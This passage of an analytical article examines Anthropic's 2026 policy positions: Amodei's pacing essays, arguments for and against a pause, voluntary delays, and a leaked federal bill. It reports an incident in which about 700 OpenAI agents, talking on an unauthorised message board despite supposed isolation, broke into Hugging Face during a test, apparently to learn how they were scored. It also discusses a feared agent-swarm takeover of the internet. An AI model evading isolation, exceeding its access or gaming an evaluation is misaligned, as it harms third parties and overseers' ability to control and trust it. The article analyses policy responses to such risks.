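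SiliconANGLE (2026) reported this as a proposal for a coordinated pause or slowdown, which goes a little further than wanting the option. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa didn't think it was a genuine call to slow down, and Reece thought a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in. Anthropic had not asked anyone to use the option. But less than five months after its chief executive called slowing down untenable, the company was publicly arguing for being able to do it.

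Amodei finally wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He meant that they should take enough time to align and protect each model and have outside evaluators confirm that they had done so, not that they should stop training.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

One of Amodei's two reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. METR's study of Anthropic later supported the general claim, although with a wide margin of error. But METR found the faster rate in data going back to October 2025. If that is right, the acceleration began about three months before Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable.

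His other reason was a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

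The incident did little economic damage, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not see the incident as OpenAI's problem alone, and wrote that similar but less severe ones had happened at Anthropic.

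The agents' behaviour is good evidence that today's methods of controlling large groups of agents can fail badly. The figure of 6 to 12 months is much more speculative, and Amodei presented it as a worry rather than a calculation. Someone could also conclude from the incident that companies need better containment, however fast they move. Amodei would presumably answer that better containment takes time to build and that the models are improving too quickly to leave enough of it.

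The incident also makes his January standard awkward, because he had said that much stronger action would need evidence of imminent, concrete danger, and by September he thought a catastrophe might be less than a year away. Advocates of a halt can fairly ask what further evidence he would need before supporting a pause.

### The three steps and the five principles

The September plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

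1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits them on a lasting basis to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while keeping their controls on exports of AI chips.

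Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government help.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which came out on 30 November, Amodei added five principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it begins to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
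2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** The voluntary arrangement from September becomes compulsory.
4. **A speed limit.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could make the wait much longer.
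5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies cannot train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security have improved to match.

The November principles go much further than the transparency laws Anthropic favoured in 2025. After the September essay, Karpf (2026) complained in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself and that all his proposals benefited Anthropic. The principles largely answer the complaint about self-regulation, because the government could block Anthropic's models as well as its rivals'.

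Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators holds up better. He points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have power because the law requires banks to admit them. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees around them will eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's investors pay them as much as its staff earn, they are hardly independent. A law could give evaluators authority, but it would also have to settle who pays them. Anthropic showed why that authority matters when it cancelled part of METR's study halfway through.

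The fifth principle has a different weakness. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving the government the power to block models but expects endless arguments about whether a model is safe enough, because the science of assessing risk is immature. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. He would rather limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could check compliance without judging how dangerous a model is, but the limit would also restrain harmless research.

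### What Amodei refuses

In the November essay, Amodei continued to reject a halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Six days later, on 6 December, he returned to the subject on X. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he opposed a pause by the American industry unless it was part of a global one that included China. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low", "but we should try". Taken together, his statements in 2026 come to this:

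| Proposal | Amodei's position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic pauses alone | Opposed, unless it comes to believe that AI cannot be safe; accepts short delays |
| American companies pause without China | Opposed |
| All democratic countries pause | Opposed in January, because authoritarian countries would continue |
| A global pause that includes China | Very unlikely, but worth trying for |
| Companies continue under a legal speed limit | In favour |

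If he was thinking in November of pauses that left China out, that only partly reconciles his November and December statements. It would explain his first reason, since a pause that bound China would keep it from building powerful AI first. But his other two reasons also apply to a global pause, which would delay AI's benefits at least as much as an American one and would be unnecessary if companies can already build AI safely by going carefully.

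Amodei said in December that people should try for a global pause. If he was right, the benefits of AI and his confidence in safety are not decisive reasons against one, and he probably believes this. In that case, the word "undesirable" obscured his main disagreements with halt advocates, which are about whether anyone can arrange a pause and what the United States should do in the meantime, much more than about whether a pause would be good.

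"Infeasible" is easier to defend, because a person can sensibly attempt something that will probably fail. But an attempt requires action, and if Anthropic's lobbyists asked the White House to propose a verified pause to China, it would be much clearer that Amodei meant what he wrote in December.

### Careless rivals

Anthropic's best-known argument is that if one company pauses alone, less careful companies will take the lead. In a note on Amodei's September essay, Stephen Downes quotes the company's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider public deliberation. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic would probably lose its place at the front by pausing for six months.

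How bad that would be depends on how much safer Anthropic makes the world by leading. Mowshowitz has a low opinion of the bargain because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Someone who thinks that Anthropic is far more careful than OpenAI and that the leader largely decides what happens will reach the opposite conclusion. Whether the leader has that much influence matters more than how careful Anthropic is, but nobody has good evidence about it.

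The argument also assumes that Anthropic would pause alone, which many halt advocates don't propose. PauseAI campaigns for an international treaty, and MIRI also wants governments to stop the whole field. Neither plan leaves a careless American company free to overtake Anthropic. The danger from careless rivals therefore explains why Anthropic doesn't pause alone, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic doesn't call for a law that stops everybody. Anthropic can consistently ask for such a law while continuing its own work, just as a factory owner can keep polluting at the legal limit while campaigning to lower it.

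Anthropic's rivals have at least been willing to talk about slowing down. Parekh writes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed Amodei's September proposal within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. In a reply quoted by Reece, Altman also promised to give evaluators employee-like access. But agreeing with an essay is easy, and Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

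### Would China stop?

Amodei's argument about China is more serious, because an American law cannot bind Chinese companies. In January he wrote that he could not see how democracies could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce a halt.

MIRI and PauseAI argue that a pause could be enforced through chips, because training a frontier model takes an enormous number of advanced ones and only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft agreement, centred on the United States and China, under which countries would limit the size of training runs and track the chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, but companies could spread their training over many smaller sites, and as algorithms improve they need fewer chips to produce the same model. An agreement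 based on chips would therefore probably work better in its first few years than later.

China's willingness to join a pause is harder to judge. Amodei has criticized people who treat conceptual arguments about misaligned AI as proof of disaster, yet his January claim about China was also a confident prediction based on incentives. Nobody has tested it by offering China a serious deal. The White House has since agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline is a much smaller step than a pause, but it shows that the two governments can agree on something.

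Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so slowing down only at home would not be enough.

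By pausing first, the United States would risk losing some of its lead before it knew whether China would cooperate. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-month pause could erase half or all of that lead, and China would have a reason to prolong the talks while it caught up. The United States could reduce this risk by setting a short deadline, or by offering to pause only once China had agreed, though the offer would then be a weaker signal.

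Amodei's plan also uses up some of the United States' lead over China. He argues that export controls and other measures can hold China back, and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. So Amodei and his critics disagree partly about how much of the lead to give up. If making AI safe will take only another year or two of careful work, his plan could succeed without an agreement with China. If Lifland is right that it will take much longer, the plan also depends on such an agreement, which Amodei considers very unlikely.

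### What to do with extra time

Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because he never heard a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying their alignment, he writes, was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine" of information about what can go wrong. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

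Amodei has a point about alignment research. Researchers could not have studied a swarm of agents breaking into another company's systems in 2023, because no such agents existed. But governments and companies could have used a pause in 2023 to pass laws, protect models from theft and work out how to verify an international agreement. All of these were behind schedule in 2026. Amodei now says that slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate, which would also have been true in 2023.

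Amodei's point about the gold mine is also a better argument for a pause than he seems to notice. If current models would keep researchers busy almost endlessly, researchers don't need new ones for some time. Amodei could reply that new models will have new faults, so people learn most by advancing slowly and studying each model. That is probably right in the long run, but it doesn't rule out stopping for a year or two to learn what they can from existing models.

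### The cost of waiting

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he has personal reasons to want this soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that would not have been treatable fifty years ago.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about eight billion. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent all of these deaths and that a one-year pause would delay this by a year. The pause would then result in 60 million more deaths. Reducing the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. By this rough calculation, the pause would be worthwhile if it reduced that chance by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

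Evan Hubinger personally estimated that chance at above 10%. If he is right, this argument would justify a year's pause that removed only about a thirteenth of the danger. It would not justify the pause to somebody who put the chance at 0.5%, even if the pause removed the danger completely.

The calculation exaggerates the harm of waiting, because AI will not prevent every death and doctors and scientists could keep using existing models during a pause. It also ignores future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for caution. But it leaves out the possibility that a pause would make disaster more likely by letting a more reckless country take the lead, so the argument again depends on China. Amodei can't reject a pause because of AI's benefits alone, since he already accepts that a slowdown of a year or two would be worthwhile despite delaying those benefits.

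### How long the delays would last

Amodei announced voluntary delays along with his proposals for Congress. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable, though staff can use it for safety and security work in the meantime. The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) quotes him as saying no safety incident or credible concern about one had prompted this, and notes that 14 days is well short of the 60 to 90 days he recommends for everyone.

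METR reported in November that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 110 days. Suppose a frontier model can complete tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours. Without a delay, the frontier would move at METR's rate to about 22 hours in 14 days, 29 hours in 60 days and 35 hours in 90 days.

These figures show how much progress normally happens during each delay, not how much the delay would prevent. Anthropic's researchers can keep working with their older models during the 14 days, so progress slows rather than stops. But the wait applies to every new frontier model, so its effects add up over several generations. Task length is also a rough measure of capability, and a 9% increase in it does not mean a model is 9% more dangerous. The doubling time might lengthen if companies could not use their newest models to build the next ones.

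Lifland's forecasting model takes account of some of this. The table shows his median estimates beside the simple calculation.

| Delay | Growth in task length over the same period | Lifland's estimate of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days after every new model | 9% | Postpones full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days after every new model | 46–77% | Postpones them by about 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
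| Six weeks before one pretraining run | 30% | Postpones dangerous capabilities by 2–3 days |

He warns that the estimates for the waiting periods are highly uncertain, and thinks the one for the six-week delay is slightly too low. He still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising.

Amodei described the six weeks as "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are only a few months behind or ahead. Lifland, by contrast, was estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive. They could both be right, because a delay can set one company back in the race and do very little to slow the field.

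Häggström (2026) is much less forgiving in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to a man driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who proposes to slow down to 50 when he ought to stop. After the second essay, he changed the proposed speed from 50 to 85. He imagines that AI might need only six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add up to just 12 weeks.

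The comparison works if more time on the road won't help the driver see the edge. Amodei thinks it will, because researchers learn something from each new model, and he would add that other companies are racing towards the same danger. But researchers can learn little in 14 days. Anthropic is volunteering to wait between a sixth and a quarter as long as he thinks the law should require. His argument about careless rivals can justify a voluntary wait shorter than the legal one, since a law would bind them too, but he hasn't explained why Anthropic should wait 14 days rather than 30.

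The delays may do more good by making time for safety and security work than by postponing a dangerous model. Constantin reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic has also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. An estimate of how many days later a dangerous model arrives leaves out this work, which could affect how dangerous the model is. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

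### OpenAI's rival proposal

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different way to slow down. According to The Next Web, they want companies to agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

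This resembles Amodei's fifth principle more than his waiting period, because a company with good enough safeguards could keep going without a fixed delay. It also needs an agreed measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A company could then make its models much better at hacking or AI research without much changing their ability to predict ordinary text.

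Kaplan's objections are strong, but Anthropic's fifth principle also depends on being able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. The company has had trouble with this in its own policy, revising the threshold for AI research several times in 2026. Any agreement to slow down would require a measure that rivals accept, and a global pause would require one that China accepts too.

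## The leaked federal bill of October 2026

Around September 2026, when Dario Amodei publicly called on AI companies to slow down, Anthropic's lobbyists were showing congressional offices a draft federal law on frontier AI. Politico published the draft on 16 October. It gave the government a way to block dangerous models, which Anthropic had been urging since June. But the power came with so many conditions that some safety advocates thought the law would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

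### From framework to draft

The draft grew out of Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a set of legislative proposals released in June with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they are allowed to fly. He proposed that qualified outsiders test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

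According to Huxiu, the framework covers a company only if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and either has AI revenue above $500 million a year or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, but the financial conditions exclude nearly every start-up. Huxiu says five companies qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

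Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says policymakers wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, so the company wrote it up as one and gave it to a few congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed on the day of the leak that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, quotes the company calling the draft's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

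### How the draft would work

The draft puts the Commerce Department in charge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe a process with five steps:

1. **Registration.** Independent evaluators register with Commerce. They certify themselves and need no licence.
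2. **Assessment.** They examine a company's models and practices for catastrophic risk. The company may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
3. **Warning.** An evaluator who finds an imminent risk must report it to Commerce within 72 hours.
4. **Petition.** If Commerce wants to stop the model, it asks a federal court in Washington, D.C. It has to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator has said.
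5. **Decision.** A judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and must consider how much a block would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Commerce has to show that the risk is foreseeable and imminent. The risk must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Automated AI research, one of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, is not on this list, although Hashim credits the draft with handling it in other ways.

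Even if no one tried to block a model, companies would have to write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to Commerce within 15 days, according to Huxiu. California already requires most of this under SB 53.

The draft also bars other federal agencies and officials from suspending a frontier model. It preempts state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. Hashim adds that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

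### One dangerous model under two bills

Critics compared the draft with a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the House bill on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties.

The Act would impose heavier duties on larger developers. The largest would undergo continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations", according to BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the development or release of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PRIA, which summarises bills for the public, says violators of such an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million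 and up to ten years in prison.

Suppose a company plans to release a model in ten days, and an outside evaluator finds a simple jailbreak that would let almost anyone use the model to attack power grids. The evaluator expects attacks to begin within days of the release and to cause about $3 billion in damage. The company thinks this is exaggerated and wants to go ahead.

Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator has until Thursday to tell Commerce. The department then has a week to gather evidence, find experts who can explain the model to a judge, file a petition and win. The predicted damage is high enough and a cyberattack is a listed cause, so the two sides will argue in court about whether the danger is foreseeable and imminent. A judge might rule within a day or two. But if the company brings its own experts and the judge wants to hear them, the model could be on sale before the judge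 rules, and no other agency may step in.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can order the company to hold the model back as soon as the secretary concludes that the risk is imminent and catastrophic. The company would presumably sue, but it would have to comply unless a judge suspended the order.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | A registered evaluator without a licence, whom the company may pay | A licensed organisation that can lose its licence |
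| Who can stop it | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The commerce secretary |
| On what evidence | Commerce's own case for a foreseeable, imminent risk above the threshold and from a listed cause | Whatever persuades the secretary that the risk is imminent and catastrophic |
| How fast | When the judge rules | When the secretary signs the order |
| While the two sides argue | The company may release the model | The company must hold it back |

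The last row matters most. Both bills would probably end up in court, but the public bears the risk of court delays under Anthropic's draft, while the company bears it under the FRONTIER Act.

The sponsors have changed the FRONTIER Act since July. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised version would still let the government block dangerous models but would not override stronger state laws. It would set no binding federal safety standards. Neither version had become law by 4 December.

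### Who should decide first

Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, thought the draft read like "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". In 2024 Calvin had defended the amendments to SB 1047 that Anthropic asked for, so it is hard to dismiss him as opposed to all compromise.

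Calvin pointed out that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. This imbalance is real but perhaps smaller than it looks. Commerce must prove a risk of catastrophe to win, so the judge would already have the danger in mind. Still, a company's lawyers could cite the statute when arguing about lost revenue and disappointed customers, while the government's lawyers would have no similar provision to cite when arguing about deaths.

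He also argued that the draft probably makes it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model than it is under existing law. Whether it does depends on how much power the government and the states have now. Nobody has much experience using older laws to stop an AI model, so the draft may have removed options that would seldom have worked. But it removed them for everybody except Commerce, which would have to meet a demanding test.

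Cimino replied to the critics on X a few days after the leak. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Cimino's answers and disputes them. On blocking, Cimino wrote that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent dangers from workplaces or chemicals. He thought the power to halt a model was substantial enough to need protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the draft did not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. If so, the ban on action by other agencies is narrower than some critics feared, and a revised text should state the exception explicitly.

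Mowshowitz objected that weighing harms against benefits makes sense for ordinary dangers such as workplace and chemical hazards, but a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He added that even workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. Cimino's own comparison therefore supports stopping the danger first and arguing about it afterwards. Mowshowitz says the government already does this with AI in an improvised way, citing its treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5, and would prefer a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court.

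Anthropic has good reason to worry about abuse. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military uses of Claude. A federal court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A commerce secretary with an unchecked power to suspend models could use it, or threaten to use it, to punish a company that had annoyed the president.

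Hashim accepts this history as an explanation for the draft but not as an excuse. He quotes Mowshowitz's earlier remark that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it worries about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone.

Congress could deal with much of the problem by letting Commerce suspend a model for a week or two, after which the order would lapse unless a judge had confirmed it. A vindictive secretary could then do only limited damage, and a dangerous model would stay off the market during the dispute. This seems compatible with everything Cimino said he wanted, so it is odd that Anthropic's draft did not include it.

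### The billion-dollar threshold

Safety advocates also thought the threshold of $1 billion or 50 casualties was too high. Cimino answered that Anthropic had taken it directly from California law and that it did not shield companies from liability, but he conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". The same figures also appear in the June discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

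Cimino's answer is accurate but leaves out a difference in how SB 53 and Anthropic's draft use the figures. In SB 53 they help define the risks a company must plan for and disclose, so a high threshold gives the company less to write about. In Anthropic's draft, the same threshold determines when the government may act. If it is high, a company can release a model expected to kill 40 people and Commerce can't block it.

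Huxiu observes that no publicly known AI safety incident has been bad enough to meet the draft's conditions. That is slightly unfair, because a judge would assess what a model might do next, and the aim is to act before anything terrible happens. The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the dollar figure. The swarm of AI agents that Amodei feared in September would cause hundreds of times the threshold damage, but a judge could reasonably say that a danger half a year away is not imminent.

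The draft also handles uncertain dangers poorly. Suppose experts agree that a model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. Releasing it would kill 500 people on average, ten times the draft's figure. But the attack probably won't happen, so a judge used to asking what is more likely than not might refuse to block the model. Most of the catastrophes that worry Anthropic's own staff are like this, unlikely but very deadly. Evan Hubinger, for example, estimates that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, which implies he thinks it probably won't. The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, so it has some of the same trouble, although a secretary could act on a 5% chance without first convincing a court.

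Mowshowitz treats the old threshold as a compromise between people who wanted it lower and an industry that wanted it higher. He thinks the balance of power has shifted since then, and that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gives legislators a concrete example they lacked. The break-in did too little damage to meet the draft's threshold. A test based on loss of control would let the government act on such a warning without having to estimate the cost of the next incident.

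### Evaluators and future rules

Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that because the evaluators need no licence, they will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The rule against payment that depends on the result does not prevent this, because a company that dislikes its audit can hire a different evaluator the next year.

The FRONTIER Act also uses private evaluators, so their use is not in itself the problem. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the Act because it lets these organisations compete and improve their methods while the government can revoke the licence of one whose work proves unreliable. Competing under that threat gives evaluators a reason to be good at finding dangers, or at least to avoid being caught missing them. Under Anthropic's draft, they have much less to lose if they do unreliable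 work.

Amodei wrote in his June essay that private evaluators should be "authorized and inspected by the government" and should work "according to certain standards". Hashim reports that the draft never allows Commerce to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The omission is strange because it makes the draft weaker than the framework it was supposed to turn into law.

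The system would also be hard to strengthen later, because many state laws would be preempted, Commerce could not write new rules, and only Congress could make changes. Hashim calls this "indefensible" given Anthropic's own expectations, since its co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a bill preempting many state safety laws should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

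On updates, Cimino mainly replied that more would follow. He wrote that the draft left out some of what Anthropic ultimately wanted in law, and that ideas such as pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. Hashim took him to be suggesting that future proposals would address some of the problems other than preemption. This is a reasonable excuse for leaving out a speed limit on AI research, which Amodei had proposed only weeks earlier. It doesn't explain the missing standards, because the June essay had already mentioned them. A clause letting Commerce update its rules would also have been the obvious way to add ideas that were not ready yet.

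The draft did improve on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praises its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment or automate AI research. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Act's sponsors, wanted to add containment language because of the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic could have offered Congress these sections as amendments to the existing bill, and would probably have been thanked for them.

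### Preemption

In June, before the leak, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). Cimino restated this position after the leak, saying that since 2024 the company had wanted Congress to override state law on AI safety only with "a very strong federal standard", and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like".

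Mowshowitz answered that the draft did not contain a very strong federal standard, and the objections to its evaluators and its blocking power support his view. Hashim says the draft would also have preempted the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's state and federal lobbyists were working against each other. The company had supported the Illinois law, whose yearly audits had not yet begun, and was campaigning for the Massachusetts reviews, which a federal law preempting state rules on outside evaluation would probably have overridden too.

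Cimino mentioned the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices as precedents for preemption, but they are poor precedents for this draft. The federal government can keep the states out of nuclear safety because a federal agency licenses every commercial reactor and can write new safety rules. Makers of high-risk medical devices generally need federal approval before they can sell them. In both cases Congress gave a federal regulator strong powers along with exclusive authority, whereas Anthropic's draft would have given Commerce the right to go to court.

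To be fair to Anthropic, July's FRONTIER Act overrode many of the same state laws, and safety advocates disliked that too. Roll Call quoted Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling preemption in the June discussion draft a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state law into a federal ceiling. That draft's preemption was at least due to expire after three years. Cimino also noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation somewhere, so a bill without preemption might get fewer votes. He could be right, but a company that wanted a strong law would normally hold back that concession until someone offered something in return.

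Anthropic accepted this criticism more fully than any other. Cimino called the preemption language "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said a new version would make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He also noted that the existing draft preserved whistleblower laws and people's right to sue under state common law. These protections are useful, but a lawsuit over a catastrophe comes only after the harm is done. Lawsuits had the same weakness in 2024, when Anthropic proposed that California rely on them in place of enforcement beforehand.

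### Bullock's challenge and Amodei's answer

In November Amodei published five principles for a federal law that were much stronger than the October draft. In early December Bullock wrote on X that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about frontier AI legislation, but that people now had to judge the company by its actions.

Amodei answered with a post of more than 2,200 words, which 凤凰网 describes at length. In it, he gave his account of SB 1047 and the later state laws. The post infuriated accelerationists, who saw a private company designing the country's laws. Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its framework into legislative language, and that he did not consider the resulting leaked text a complete bill or even a first draft of one.

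He admitted two mistakes and took responsibility for both. His team should not have made the language look like a finished bill, because anyone who saw a leaked copy would take it for one, and the text was too broad on preemption. He said he had never read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a real bill, he said, he would have read every word twice, as he did with SB 1047, spent weeks talking to members of Congress and probably published the text.

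The explanation is believable, and it makes the draft weaker evidence of what Amodei himself wants. It is less reassuring about the company, whose staff gave Congress a text that would have overridden several state safety laws. Amodei, who says he spent hours a day on a single California bill, had not looked at it. In October Anthropic had also told the press that Congress should act on these policies, which is strange if the document was not meant to become law.

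Unfinished drafts can also matter a great deal. Amodei says the people who wrote SB 53 used Anthropic's draft of that bill as a source. Congressional staff could have borrowed from the federal draft in the same way, including the parts he now regrets.

Amodei did not concede Bullock's main point. He insisted that Anthropic's actions had been highly consistent with its words, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he described the company's position on regulation as unchanged. Bullock has the better case on the draft itself, which fell short of Anthropic's published framework on evaluators and its stated policy on preemption. Amodei could fairly reply that Anthropic's support for audits in Illinois and outside evaluations in Massachusetts should count too.

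He also did not give up on the courts, which he thinks can make a regulator stricter. Even if he is right, this is only a reason to make Commerce justify its decisions. Commerce could do that after suspending a model, so the model need not stay on sale in the meantime.

Amodei said Anthropic would support the five principles and that he would campaign for strong rules in the states and in Congress over the coming months. The principles' test for blocking a model is an unacceptable risk to the public, a far lower bar than an imminent billion-dollar disaster from one of three causes. But Anthropic does not appear to have published a replacement for the October text by 8 December, seven weeks after Cimino promised to revise it. Until it does, legislators cannot tell whether Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block a model itself or only to ask a judge to do so.

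## Protests, blockades and hunger strikes

Some halt advocates have tried to reach the public and Anthropic's staff by protesting at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Since September 2025, they have marched there, blocked the doors and gone on hunger strike.

### Guido Reichstadter's 30 days

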